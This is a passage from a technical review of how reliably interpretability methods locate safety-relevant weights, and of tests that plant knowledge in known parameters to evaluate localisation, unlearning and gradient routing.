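With c at 0.8, the IoU is 0.67 for two sets, 0.44 for five, 0.29 for ten and 0.04 for a hundred, although the core is the same size in all four cases. Li and colleagues asked whether the overlap settles at a stable value as they add datasets. Under these assumptions, the IoU would keep falling towards zero even though every new set contained the same core. Counting the members common to all the sets would better test whether a stable region exists.

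With a ten-way IoU of 0.29, the core can be at most 80% of each set. It is smaller if the remaining weights each appear in several sets instead of one. This table shows the possibilities for ten sets of equal size, if every pair overlaps equally.

| Number of sets that each non-core weight appears in | Share of each set in the core | Pairwise IoU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0.67 |
| 3 | 58% | 0.50 |
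| 5 | 45% | 0.53 |
| 9 | 31% | 0.86 |

With a ten-way IoU of 0.29, the core of parameters shared by all ten sets could make up between 31% and 80% of each set. The pairwise IoU could be between 0.50 and 0.86, and it is highest when the core is smallest. Wanda's lowest ten-way IoU, 0.55, implies a core of between 58% and 92% of each set.

In NLSR's result for Mistral-7B, any common core must be much smaller. Each of the ten sets contains 20% of the added weights. Their union is at most all of the added weights, so an IoU of 0.01 means that at most 1% of the added weights are in every set, which is a twentieth of each set.

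Overlap between thresholded sets also understates how closely the underlying scores agree. If two sets of scores are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.9, their top 1% share only a little over half their members, which gives an IoU of about 0.37. Li and colleagues suggest that a safety region could lack a precise boundary.

### Removing the general-purpose weights

The common core includes weights that the model needs for any response. In the example with 80 common members, suppose that 50 of them also matter for ordinary instructions, and that none of the unique members do. Removing those 50 leaves 30 common members and 20 unique ones in each set. The ten-way IoU falls from 0.29 to 0.13, although the datasets and the scores haven't changed. If half of the common members and half of the unique ones had mattered for ordinary instructions, removing them would have left the IoU at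 0.29.

The large falls in overlap that Li and colleagues report therefore show that the stable members were disproportionately general ones. When they used SNIP on Llama-2-7B-Chat and removed the top 2% of weights for ordinary instructions from the top 1% for safety, the IoU fell from 0.29 to 0.18. The largest possible core fell less, from 80% to 69% of each set. The falls were larger for SafeNeuron on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, from 0.58 to 0.19 for the IoU and from 93% to 70% for the largest possible core.

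High overlap can also come from general-purpose weights, which is why the KLoB benchmark corrects for the overlap between unrelated facts. Wanda's score includes the size of the weight, which is the same for every dataset, and this probably explains some of its advantage over SNIP. A similar comparison with an unrelated behaviour would show how much of the agreement is specific to safety.

Li and colleagues used a single sample of ordinary instructions, so their results don't show how much the remaining weights depend on the choice of control set. The sample's size also matters, because a sample of 128 instructions will miss some general-purpose weights near the threshold and leave them in the supposedly safety-specific set.

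### Sampling noise and real differences between datasets

Two datasets can flag different weights because they represent different behaviour, or only because each is a small sample. *Decentralized Instruction Tuning* (Choi and Kim, 2026) gives an idea of how large the sampling effect can be. Choi and Kim wanted to train copies of a model separately on groups of tasks with compatible gradients, so they needed to know how many examples give a reliable gradient. For each of 100 image-and-text tasks, they measured the cosine similarity between the gradient from a few examples and the gradient from 1,000. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

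| Examples | Average similarity to the gradient from 1,000 examples |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.683 |
| 100 | 0.762 |
| 200 | 0.847 |
| 500 | 0.940 |

These figures probably overstate how well two independent samples from the same task would agree, because the small samples appear to be part of the 1,000 examples. If each example's gradient is the sum of a common part and independent noise, the result for 200 examples implies a similarity of about 0.65 between two separate samples of 200, and below 0.6 between two samples of 128, the number used with SNIP and Wanda.

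Gradient similarity doesn't translate directly into an IoU for safety weights. Scores that take the absolute value for each example before averaging will vary less, and short refusals resemble one another more than answers to questions about images do. But the similarities are low enough that any study with 128 examples per dataset should measure its own sampling noise.

The nine PKU-SafeRLHF samples provide such a measurement because their average text embeddings are almost identical. Li and colleagues added datasets one at a time for SafeNeuron on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, after removing the general-purpose neurons. Adding another PKU-SafeRLHF sample last lowered the IoU by 3.3%, while adding the original dataset last, which came from a different source, lowered it by 23.7%, to 0.19. In pairwise comparisons, the original dataset's overlap with each sample was at least 0.10 lower than the overlap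 between any two samples.

The source of the data therefore matters. But judging by the same numbers, the nine samples had an IoU of only about 0.25 before the original dataset was added. Most of the disagreement was already present among samples from one source, so it can't come from a difference in what the datasets represent. NLSR supports this too, since it used ten datasets from one collection and had the lowest overlap of all.

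Larger samples would show whether this disagreement is noise. If the IoU among PKU-SafeRLHF samples rose towards 1 with several thousand examples each, the method would have a stable answer, and 128 or 200 examples would be too few to find it. Huang and colleagues found high overlap between two halves of a mathematics dataset, which suggests that averaging over many examples can make the flagged parameters much more consistent. Li and colleagues kept each method's original sample size, so they didn't test this.

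### One kind of harm at a time

In a second experiment, Li and colleagues gave each dataset a single subject. They made five datasets for SNIP and Wanda, covering cybercrime, drugs, national security, human trafficking and violence. They made twelve for SafeNeuron, adding subjects such as copyright and privacy. They then checked whether datasets with more similar requests led to more similar sets of flagged parameters.

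For SNIP and Wanda, the correlation between the similarity of two datasets and the overlap of their flagged weights was between 0.51 and 0.77. Removing the general-purpose weights barely changed these correlations. SNIP and Wanda scores may therefore reflect the subject of a request as well as the refusal. For SafeNeuron, the correlation was only 0.12 to 0.28.

The evidence for SNIP is weak, because five datasets make only ten pairs. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, its correlations of 0.51 to 0.55 had p-values of 0.10 to 0.13, so unrelated data would produce correlations this strong at least a tenth of the time. Wanda's correlations were stronger, with p-values of about 0.01. But each dataset appears in four of the ten pairs, so the pairs aren't independent and the p-values are probably too low.

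Li and colleagues apply their condition even to datasets about different kinds of harm. This is demanding, because a model could use different weights to recognise requests for drugs and requests for pirated books, but the same weights to refuse both. A method that flagged partly different weights for the two subjects would then be correct, and only the weights used for refusal should stay the same. Low overlap alone therefore doesn't show that a method is unreliable.

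### The layer method that could not be reproduced

The first of SafeLayer's two stages compares the model's internal vectors, layer by layer, for pairs of ordinary questions with those for pairs of one ordinary and one harmful question. The two kinds of pair look alike in the early layers and begin to differ in the middle layers, which gives a first estimate of where the safety layers are. Li and colleagues repeated this with ten datasets of harmful questions on four models and found the same pattern at closely corresponding layers every time.

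The second stage is meant to find the exact range. It multiplies all the weights in a group of layers by a constant, expands the group one layer at a time, and counts how often the model refuses harmless questions that sound harmful, such as how to kill a Python process. If the constant is above 1, refusals should rise until the group contains all the safety layers, then fall.

Li and colleagues used 731 such questions from the original study and two new sets of the same size. On the new sets, refusals in Llama 2 peaked at several points instead of one. The candidate upper limits were layers 16, 20, 24 and 29 for Llama 2, and layers 13, 16 and 28 for Llama 3. For Phi-3, the constant was below 1 and refusals should have reached a minimum, but the new sets produced no clear minimum.

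Some of this failure may come from how they counted refusals. The original code for that step was unavailable, so they used GPT-4 as a judge. GPT-4 agreed closely with a human on 100 answers from each model, but its refusal counts for Llama 2 didn't match the published ones, even before any change to the model's weights. The first stage was stable, but it only measures the model's activations, so it doesn't show which layers control refusals.

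### Overlap between tasks and between versions of a task

Research on circuits shows that components can be stable without being specific to a task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied six tasks, including addition, logic and school science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they used gradients to score every attention head and MLP block, and kept the top 10%. They defined the task's circuit as the components kept for at least half of the examples.

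A median of 88.6% of an example's components belonged to the task's circuit with one scoring method, and 78.4% with another. But ablating a different task's circuit lowered accuracy almost as much as ablating the task's own, with an average difference of 0.7 percentage points for the first method and 5.4 for the second. The circuits were stable largely because they contained many of the same MLP blocks whatever the task.

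When Li and Subramani scored single MLP neurons instead, only about 4% of the neurons flagged for an example belonged to the task's circuit. These circuits were much more specific, and ablating one did far more damage to its own task than to the others. For most tasks, it also did more damage than ablating the same number of random neurons. A small set of stable neurons can therefore be important even when most of the flagged neurons change from one example to the next. However, stability doesn't guarantee importance. The components for the logic task were stable, but ablating them did little more damage than ablating random ones.

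The choice of scoring method changed the circuits more than the choice of task did. The circuits that the two methods found for the same task had an average IoU of 0.23, whereas those that the first method found for two different tasks had an average IoU of 0.56. Testing a single method on many datasets would not reveal this disagreement between methods.

In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) changed the wording, complexity or subject matter of a task without changing what the model had to do. Their circuits consisted of the top 5% of connections between components. They scored each circuit on how well it preserved the model's preference for the right answer when the rest of the model received a different prompt. A score of 0 means the circuit did no better than an empty circuit, and 1 means it did as well as the full model.

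Of the 136 pairs of task versions compared in three models, 43 had circuits that each worked for the other version too. In 86 pairs, only one of the two circuits transferred, and in 7 neither did. In one task, the prompt lists which object is in which box and ends with a question about one of the boxes. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit found with questions about the first object scored 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

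The overlap between two circuits poorly predicted whether they would transfer, meaning whether one could replace the other. The median intersection over union (IoU) was 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both directions, 0.55 for those that transferred in one, and 0.45 for those that transferred in neither. All three are far above the 0.03 expected for random sets of this size.

High agreement between mixed datasets can also be misleading. Rai and colleagues combined arithmetic problems with the questions about boxes and searched for a single circuit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The combined circuit scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on boxes, at least as high as the circuits found for each task alone. But the arithmetic circuit scored −0.17 on boxes, and the box circuit scored 0.12 on arithmetic. Of the connections in the combined circuit, 28% were in both separate circuits, 15% only in the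 arithmetic one and 55% only in the box one.

Most of the safety datasets mix many kinds of harm in a similar way. If a model used different weights to refuse each kind, ten datasets with the same mixture could still flag nearly the same combination of weights. In that case, even perfect overlap would reflect the consistent mixture rather than a single mechanism for refusing.

### Stability when only the seed changes

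A difference between the parameters a method flags on two datasets means less if the flagged parameters also vary on a single dataset. In *Where, What, and How to Forget*, Das and Roy (2026) tested LOCUS, their method for removing hazardous knowledge, for such variation. LOCUS pairs each hazardous question with a harmless one on the same topic, swaps activations between them one module (such as a single weight matrix) at a time, and measures how the model's preference for the right answer changes. Within the modules that have the most effect, LOCUS selects individual weights by the magnitude of weight times gradient.

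Das and Roy kept the dataset fixed and repeated the localisation with different random seeds.

| Model | IoU of selected modules | Rank correlation of module scores |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Gemma-3-4B-IT | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.65 | 0.70 |

These results are for modules, of which a model has a few hundred, and don't show how stable the selection of single weights is. About a quarter to a third of the modules selected in either of two runs were selected in only one of them. This method could therefore be expected to reach an IoU of at most about 0.7 between two *different* datasets.

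In a separate analysis, Das and Roy ran the localisation four times each for biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Runs on the same subject generally agreed more than runs on different subjects, but some same-subject pairs agreed only weakly. Das and Roy call the rankings "reproducible, but not invariant" and attribute part of the variation to which questions the method samples. So even a comparison of seeds may include some sampling noise.

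Removing biology knowledge from Qwen3-8B with the full LOCUS method lowered accuracy on hazardous biology questions from 64.8% to 37.8%, but accuracy on cybersecurity questions fell only from 61.7% to 61.2%. This suggests that some differences between target sets are useful, because removing biology knowledge should change different weights from removing cybersecurity knowledge. But LOCUS also trains the selected weights on questions from the chosen subject, so the result doesn't show that localisation alone made the removal selective.

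### What to report about stability

A single IoU can't distinguish noise, general-purpose weights and real differences between datasets. A study of stability should therefore report:

- The size of each flagged set, the number of members common to all of them, and the average pairwise IoU. For comparison across studies, it should also give the pairwise IoU expected by chance at the chosen threshold.
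- The correlation between scores before thresholding, and the overlap at several thresholds.
- The overlap between independent samples from one source, at several sample sizes, alongside the overlap between sources. If two samples from one source have an IoU of 0.67 and two sources have an IoU of 0.60, the source explains little of the disagreement. If the first figure is 0.95, it explains most of it.
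- The overlap with flagged sets for unrelated behaviours, before and after removing the general-purpose weights, and the effect of changing the control set.
- The variation from random seeds and from the choice of scoring method.

A study should also test how ablating the flagged weights affects behaviour on data from another source. For refusals, a researcher could ablate the weights found with AdvBench and count refusals of PKU-SafeRLHF requests, then do the reverse. If both ablations stop refusals on both datasets without harming other abilities, the difference between the two sets of weights may not matter in practice. Ablating only the weights found with both datasets would show whether they are enough to account for the effect.

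Li and colleagues leave the connection between overlap and behaviour to future work, but it could help explain conflicting results on freezing weights. They cite two studies in which freezing the flagged neurons or layers during fine-tuning preserved safety, whereas Wei and colleagues found that fine-tuning still undid safety when the flagged weights were frozen. The frozen weights may have been only those that one dataset happened to flag, so fine-tuning could still change others that matter just as much.

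## Tests on knowledge planted in known parameters

A method can flag the same parameters on every dataset and still be wrong. To check whether they are the right ones, a researcher must know the true location in advance, and nobody does for a pretrained model. One substitute is to treat the parameters flagged by a trusted method as the truth and test other methods against them. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) point out in *LACUNA* that this is circular, because the comparison measures only how far the two methods agree. Suppose a researcher takes the neurons with the highest integrated gradients as the true location of a fact. A slightly modified version of integrated gradients would then score very well, while a better method that also found backup neurons would score lower for including them.

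Planting knowledge avoids the circularity. The researcher chooses some parameters, then trains the model on information it has not seen before, letting only those parameters change. The rest of the network still helps to produce the answer, for instance by processing the question, but the model's new ability to answer comes from the changes to the chosen parameters.

### Finding one sentence in chosen neurons

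Chang, Thomason and Jia (2024), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, planted 156 sentences defining things that became well known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus. Their four models, with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters, had all learned from older text. For each sentence they took a fresh copy of the model, chose 0.1% or 1% of the MLP value vectors at random, and trained only those until the model could recite the sentence from its first word. The test is whether a method can name the neurons that these vectors belong to. They compared five methods:

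- Hard Concrete trains a mask over all the neurons and pushes each switch towards fully on or fully off.
- Slimming trains a similar mask, but leaves most switches partly on.
- Zero-Out ablates every neuron in turn and records the exact change in the loss.
- Integrated gradients works much as in Dai and colleagues' study.
- Activations multiplies the size of a neuron's activation by the length of its value vector, and uses no gradients.

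The table gives each method's recall, which is the percentage of the neurons holding the planted sentence that the method flagged. The sentence was planted in 0.1% of neurons, and each method flagged 0.1% of neurons.

| Method | GPT-2 (124M) | GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | Pythia (2.8B) | Pythia (6.9B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 56.4 | 47.5 | 48.5 | 46.4 |
| Slimming | 58.9 | 35.4 | 48.3 | 48.5 |
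| Zero-Out | 54.1 | 14.3 | 16.5 | not run |
| Integrated gradients | 53.5 | 13.8 | 18.0 | 29.3 |
| Activations | 11.1 | 7.5 | 21.6 | 34.0 |
| Random choice | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

All five methods did far better than chance. When Chang and colleagues let the methods flag 0.5% of the neurons instead, Hard Concrete found 68% to 94% of the planted ones, depending on the model. They rank Hard Concrete slightly above Slimming, then Zero-Out and integrated gradients about equal, and Activations last. The order of the lower three is not fully settled, because Activations beat integrated gradients in both Pythia models when the sentence was planted in 0.1% of the neurons.

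Zero-Out measures exactly how the loss changes when a single neuron is removed, yet it found no more than about a sixth of the planted neurons in the two larger models where Chang and colleagues ran it. Better estimates of that change would not have helped. Chang and colleagues think the masks did better because they take many neurons into account at once. The masks were also much faster. For one passage in the largest model, Slimming took about 12 seconds and Hard Concrete about a minute, compared with 43 minutes for integrated gradients and 8.5 hours for Zero-Out.

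Recall was lower when the sentence was in 1% of the neurons and the methods flagged 1%. Hard Concrete then found 30% to 50% of them, and integrated gradients 4% to 21%. With ten times as many neurons available, some may contribute little to the sentence, and correctly leaving those out would lower a method's recall. The test also makes the task easier by having each method flag the same share of neurons in every layer, which suits neurons that the researchers scattered at random over all the layers. Recall was lower when the methods had to choose across the whole network.

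### Dropping out the neurons behind memorised text

The second benchmark in the same study uses text that the models memorised in ordinary training, so the true location is unknown. Chang and colleagues collected 505 memorised passages for each of the two Pythia models and 105 for GPT-2 XL. For each passage, they flagged neurons, set them to zero, and measured how many of the passage's tokens the model still predicted correctly. The other memorised passages served as the control set. The table shows the fall in accuracy, in percentage points, for the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model after they zeroed 0.5% of the neurons in every layer except the first.

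| Method | Target passage | Other memorised passages |
|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 53.2 | 10.5 |
| Slimming | 45.1 | 7.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 30.3 | 2.1 |
| Zero-Out | 25.9 | 2.5 |
| Activations | 25.5 | 6.1 |
| Random choice | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The masks again rank first on the target passage, and Chang and colleagues conclude that the two benchmarks agree. But the masks also do the most damage to other passages. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, removing the neurons Hard Concrete selected lowered the score by 57.7 points on the target passage and 14.7 points on the others.

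A method that erases more usually does more damage, so it is fairer to compare methods at similar levels of erasure. Removing 0.1% of the neurons with Hard Concrete erased about as much of the target as removing 0.5% with integrated gradients. At these settings, Hard Concrete damaged other passages in the largest model by 3.8 points and integrated gradients by 4.9. In GPT-2 XL, the damage was 2.4 points for Hard Concrete and 3.4 for integrated gradients, which also erased somewhat more of the target. Integrated gradients was clearly more specific only in the 2.8-billion-parameter model, where it did 2.1 points of damage compared with 3.7 for Hard Concrete. Hard Concrete therefore needs a fifth as many neurons for similar erasure, and the neurons it flags are not generally less specific.

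No method isolated a single passage. In GPT-2 XL, removing the neurons that Hard Concrete identified for one postal address also damaged the model's recall of other addresses, and something similar happened among poems, Shakespeare and the Bible. The method may have failed to separate the passages, or the model may use some of the same neurons for all of them. The tests with planted sentences can't distinguish these explanations, because each copy of the model contained only one planted sentence.

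Chang and colleagues also tried removing the same number of neurons from a single layer. This erased much less of the target passage than spreading the removals across many layers, except in the bottom layer, where it damaged all the memorised passages. Naturally memorised text therefore seems to depend on neurons in many layers.

### Updating the right neurons and random ones

Finding the planted neurons is useful for unlearning only if updating them works better than updating other neurons. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested this on two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, using TOFU, a set of 4,000 question-answer pairs about invented authors. They used a tenth of the pairs as the forget set and the rest as the retain set.

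Lee and colleagues measured knowledge by extraction strength. If a model needs the first 30% of an answer before it can complete the rest correctly, its extraction strength is 0.7. Unlearning should lower extraction strength on the forget set and preserve it on the retain set. Because a method can always remove more knowledge by damaging the model more, they compared whole trade-off curves. For each method, they blended the model's weights from before and after unlearning in 21 proportions, plotted forgetting against retention for each blend, and took the area under the curve. A larger area means a better trade-off. They also measured forgetting at the point where general performance on the TOFU tests had dropped to 95% of its original level.

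In their first experiment, they trained the models on all the questions without planting knowledge in known parameters. They then used three methods to choose the top 10% of value vectors: Activations; MemFlex, which finds places where the forget and retain gradients point in different directions; and WAGLE, adapted to score vectors instead of single weights. They ran negative preference optimisation on the chosen vectors only.

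| Value vectors updated | Area, Llama 3.1 (8B) | Area, OLMo 2 (7B) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.529 | 0.582 |
| Activations | 0.522 | 0.542 |
| WAGLE | 0.525 | 0.517 |
| MemFlex | 0.491 | 0.508 |

Random vectors gave the best trade-off in both models. In Llama, the gap between random vectors and WAGLE was smaller than the variation between random choices, but random vectors were clearly better at the 95% point. In follow-up tests on Llama, the researchers tried updating 5% of the vectors and tried another unlearning method. In both cases, WAGLE had a slightly larger area than random selection but was worse at the 95% point. When they scored single weights, as WAGLE's designers intended, WAGLE was slightly worse than random selection on both measures.

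Lee and colleagues adjusted the learning rate until each method had removed almost all of the target knowledge. In Llama, random vectors needed a learning rate six times as high as the vectors flagged by Activations or WAGLE. The flagged vectors therefore probably had more influence on the answers, but changing them harmed the retained answers at least as much as changing random vectors did.

These results could still mean only that the three methods chose badly. Lee and colleagues therefore planted the knowledge, in three steps.

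1. They trained the whole model on the retain set. The result had never seen the forget set, so it was what perfect unlearning should produce.
2. They chose 10% of the value vectors at random and trained only these on the forget set.
3. They chose another 10% at random from the remaining vectors. Then they unlearned the forget set twice, once by updating only the vectors that held it and once by updating only the other group.

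They repeated this with five random choices of vectors, four unlearning methods and both models. Updating the true vectors gave a larger average area than updating the others in four of the eight combinations of method and model, and a smaller one in the remaining four. The p-value was above 0.3 for every combination on both measures, so chance could easily explain the differences. On a second dataset, of invented personal records, the areas were 0.482 for the true vectors and 0.473 for the others, with a p-value of 0.44.

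A p-value above 0.3 doesn't prove that the location makes no difference, and five repetitions could miss a small benefit. But a large benefit from knowing the true location should have shown up in these results.

Unlearning methods usually train only on the model's final outputs, so they might not benefit from knowing which parameters hold the knowledge. To rule this out, Lee and colleagues trained the chosen vectors to make each layer's MLP output match that of the model that had never seen the forget set. Vectors outside the planted location could reproduce these outputs about as well as those inside it.

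This can happen because an MLP's output is a sum over all its neurons. Suppose that planting a fact changed one neuron's value vector by d, and that the neuron has an activation of 2 on the question. The output then changes by 2d. If another neuron has an activation of 1 there, changing its value vector by −2d cancels the effect. The second neuron will also add some multiple of −2d to other texts on which it is active, but training can favour combinations of neurons whose side effects are small. Many combinations are available, since 10% of the value vectors in the Llama model is about 46,000 vectors of 4,096 numbers each, and the forget set has only 400 questions. A much smaller group might cancel the planted knowledge less easily.

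After such a cancellation, the change that encodes the fact is still in the first neuron. Lee and colleagues did not run a relearning test, so their results don't show whether the model would relearn the knowledge more easily after they updated the wrong vectors.

### LACUNA: personal details in single weights

Boglioni and colleagues, at Mila and McGill University, built LACUNA, a testbed with planted knowledge that includes such a test. It contains two models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, that have learned the personal details of invented people. The researchers divided 1,200 of these people into six groups and assigned each group a random 5% of the individual weights. No weight belongs to more than one group. The assigned weights come from all the layers except the last two, and exclude the input embeddings and the normalisation layers.

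The training text included 4.3 billion tokens of ordinary text, 1.4 billion tokens of text about the invented people, and 2 billion tokens of questions and answers about them. The text about the invented people took forms such as encyclopedia articles and social media posts. Training on text about a person could change only the weights of that person's group, while training on ordinary text could change any weight. The questions varied in wording (such as "Where was she born?" and "In which city was she born?") and often came after other details about the person. Finally, the researchers trained small additions to the last two layers on details about other people, so that the models would answer questions in the right format.

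LACUNA trained the same weights on both the statements and the questions about a person, so it can't show whether a model would normally use different weights for the two. The researchers tested the models with questions, including reworded ones.

The forget set consisted of three groups, so its knowledge was in 15% of the weights covered by the masks. The other three groups made up the retain set. For each of four kinds of detail (email address, phone number, birth city and driver's licence), the researchers tested unlearning on 100 people to forget and 100 to retain. The details to retain were always of a different kind from those to forget, because some methods had failed to separate details of the same kind.

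LACUNA measures localisation precision by how well the changes made during unlearning distinguish the weights in the forget groups from all the others. It uses the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which equals the probability that a randomly chosen weight from the forget groups has a higher score than a randomly chosen weight from elsewhere. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The simplest score is the size of a weight's change. If three weights in the forget groups changed by 3, 2 and 1, and two other weights by 2.5 and 0.5, the weight from the forget groups changed more in four of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.67. Boglioni and colleagues calculated several scores, including some that measure whether unlearning reversed the change from planting, and reported the highest AUC for each method.

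| Method | How it chooses weights | AUC, email addresses, 1B model |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | Edits MLP output matrices in layers picked in advance | 0.500 |
| MemFlex | Uses gradients to pick modules, then trains those | 0.500 |
| SimNPO | Trains without choosing a location | 0.515 |
| OracleGrad | Trains only the planted weights | 0.915 |

The results were nearly the same for the other details and for the larger model. SimNPO scored 0.513 to 0.516 on birth cities, so facts about places did not stand out. However, if models tend to store such facts in particular parameters, random masks would hardly show this.

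These figures are weaker evidence about importance scores than they seem. OracleGrad's AUC is high because the researchers gave it the true mask and let it change only the weights in that mask. AlphaEdit and MemFlex choose whole matrices or modules, and a random 15% of the weights in each are planted, so no choice of modules could separate the planted weights from the rest. Boglioni and colleagues also calculated the AUC within the chosen modules, but it was no higher. SimNPO can change any weight. If its optimiser was Adam, which tends to move all weights by similar amounts, the size of the changes would reveal little about which weights mattered. Researchers could use the planted masks to test SNIP, Wanda or integrated gradients directly, by checking whether the highest scores fall on the planted weights, but the study doesn't report such a test.

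In the 1-billion-parameter model, OracleGrad reduced the share of correct tokens in the email addresses to be forgotten to 1.6%, compared with 17.7% for SimNPO, 36.8% for MemFlex and 63.2% for AlphaEdit. It preserved the details that were meant to be kept. In the larger model, SimNPO lowered the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 25 to 31 points, while OracleGrad never changed it by more than 1.5. However, SimNPO removed phone numbers more completely in both models.

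For the relearning test, the researchers trained each unlearned model to answer questions about other people whose details it had memorised. They then questioned it 200 times and counted how many of the 100 people in the forget set had their details exposed at least once. Models unlearned with AlphaEdit and MemFlex exposed many people's email addresses, those unlearned with SimNPO exposed fewer, and those unlearned with OracleGrad exposed the fewest. For phone numbers and driver's licences, SimNPO resisted the test as well as OracleGrad did. The larger model exposed nobody's phone number after unlearning with MemFlex, and the researchers can't explain why. The larger model leaked less in general, but they don't know whether it had forgotten more or the test was too weak for it.

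### Whether knowing the true location helps

Lee and colleagues found no benefit from updating the true location, but Boglioni and colleagues conclude that precise targeting makes unlearning more effective and more lasting. The two experiments differ in most of the ways that could affect the result.

| | Fictitious authors | LACUNA |
|---|---|---|
| What held the knowledge | 10% of MLP value vectors | 15% of single weights in almost all layers |
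| How it was planted | Training on the forget set alone, after everything else | Mixed with billions of tokens of other text |
| Where the retained facts were | Anywhere in the model | Partly in other weights set aside for them |
| Outcome | Trade-off between forgetting and retention | Forgetting, retention and relearning |
| Comparison | A random set of equal size, with the same unlearning method | Three different unlearning methods |

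The last row weakens LACUNA's conclusion most. OracleGrad is given the true location, but it also changes far fewer weights than SimNPO and trains on a different objective, which raises the loss on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set. Any of these differences could explain its advantage. Running the same objective on an equally large random set of other weights would separate these explanations, but *LACUNA* does not report this test in its main experiments or appendices. The random set could be drawn from the 70% of weights covered by the masks that belong to none of the six groups.

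The third row may also favour OracleGrad, because the retained people's details are tied to weights that OracleGrad cannot change. In a normal model, and in Lee and colleagues' experiment, retained knowledge may not have its own weights.

Lee and colleagues' experiment is therefore the better evidence on whether using the true location improves the trade-off between forgetting and retention, because it changed only the location. They have no evidence on whether using the true location makes forgetting more permanent, and LACUNA's evidence on this is suggestive but mixed. Both findings could be right, because changes to a random set of weights could cancel the planted answers as well as changes to the true ones could remove them, and further training could then disturb the cancellation and bring the answers back. Running the same relearning test on LACUNA's masks and a random control would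 show whether this happens.

### Confining knowledge while the model learns it

The proposal by Shilov and colleagues to confine unwanted knowledge to removable weights builds on gradient routing. This technique, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, controls which weights each training example may change. In each layer, the new variant, selective gradient masking, reserves one of 32 attention heads and a few dozen MLP neurons for the unwanted subject. It then treats the training text in three ways:

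- On text labelled as unwanted, the model runs normally, but only the reserved weights change.
- On text labelled as safe, the reserved weights are switched off, so the model learns to manage without them.
- On all other text, training proceeds as usual and can change any weight.

The earlier version of gradient routing blocked gradients at the activations. This also distorted the gradients of other weights, and training on unwanted text still changed some weights that the developer would keep.

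The main attraction is that deleting the reserved weights can also remove most of what a model learned from unwanted text that nobody labelled. Shilov and colleagues trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted subject, and left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 tokens of it, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. Measurements of the gradients suggest that this is because unlabelled Spanish text also mostly changes the reserved weights once they have begun to specialise in Spanish. Leakage of Spanish into the other weights fell as they increased the model from 8 to 64 million parameters.

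They also trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology. For comparison, a weak filter removed only biology articles from the training data, and a strict filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and environmental science. They expressed each final loss as a compute penalty, where 5% means that an ordinary model would reach the same loss with 5% less computation. The last column shows how much biology text each model needed in later training to match the ordinary model's loss on biology.

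| Method | Penalty, biology | Penalty, related sciences | Penalty, other subjects | Biology tokens to recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% | 92 million |

The filtered models improved on other subjects because the computation saved by filtering was used to train them on those subjects. Selective gradient masking slightly reduced general ability, but preserved more knowledge of the related sciences than the strict filter did.

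The recovery test is harsher than LACUNA's because it trains the model on the removed subject itself. It also has a better control, since the filtered models had seen little biology. A model treated with RMU, which unlearns after training by scrambling the model's internal vectors on the unwanted subject, recovered after only 13 million tokens. A model trained with selective gradient masking needed seven times as many, about the same as a filtered model. The masked model was slightly weaker overall, but that doesn't fully explain its slower recovery. When Shilov and colleagues compared it with filtered models that they had stopped early, at a similar level of general ability, it relearned biology about as slowly as the weakly filtered one. It improved faster at first, which suggests that some of the biology was easier to recover.

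These models were small, and the experiments measured loss instead of dangerous abilities. Deleting the weights also can't stop someone from putting the missing information in the prompt. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) reports later gradient routing experiments on models of up to 8 billion parameters in reinforcement learning and 32 billion in supervised fine-tuning. The largest earlier model had 5 billion.

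### Whether planted knowledge is like ordinary knowledge

A method that finds planted knowledge will find ordinary knowledge only if models store the two in similar ways. Some evidence suggests that confining knowledge to known parameters changes how well a model learns. Boglioni and colleagues found that LACUNA's models memorised fewer details than models trained on the same text without masks. When each group had only 1% or 2% of the weights, neither model memorised enough to be usable, so the researchers settled on 5%.

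Selective gradient masking has the same problem. In the main Wikipedia experiment, the model was already poor at biology before the deletion, with a compute penalty of 85%. Much of the apparent removal was therefore a failure to learn. Shilov and colleagues reduced this penalty to 30% by reserving more neurons and letting biology text change some of the shared weights, including the embeddings. The penalty after deletion then fell from 99% to 88%, which is lower than with either filter. At least in these experiments, the model learned biology better when it could store some of it in weights that it also used for other things.

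Random planting also fixes at random which weights hold the new information. Ordinary training changes whichever weights reduce the loss most easily, and these may be ones that already handle similar facts. Planting spreads the information evenly, including over weights that ordinary training would hardly have used. Boglioni and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise which weights belonged to which mask, and it did little better than guessing, so the masks left no obvious statistical trace in the weights. The model may still use those weights differently from how it would have used weights selected by ordinary training.

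Lee and colleagues tried to limit the difference from ordinary training by planting the knowledge in enough value vectors that the model learned it about as well as when all its parameters could change. They acknowledge that their result may still not carry over. If it doesn't, the true location could matter less, because ordinary knowledge is probably spread more widely and shares more of its weights.

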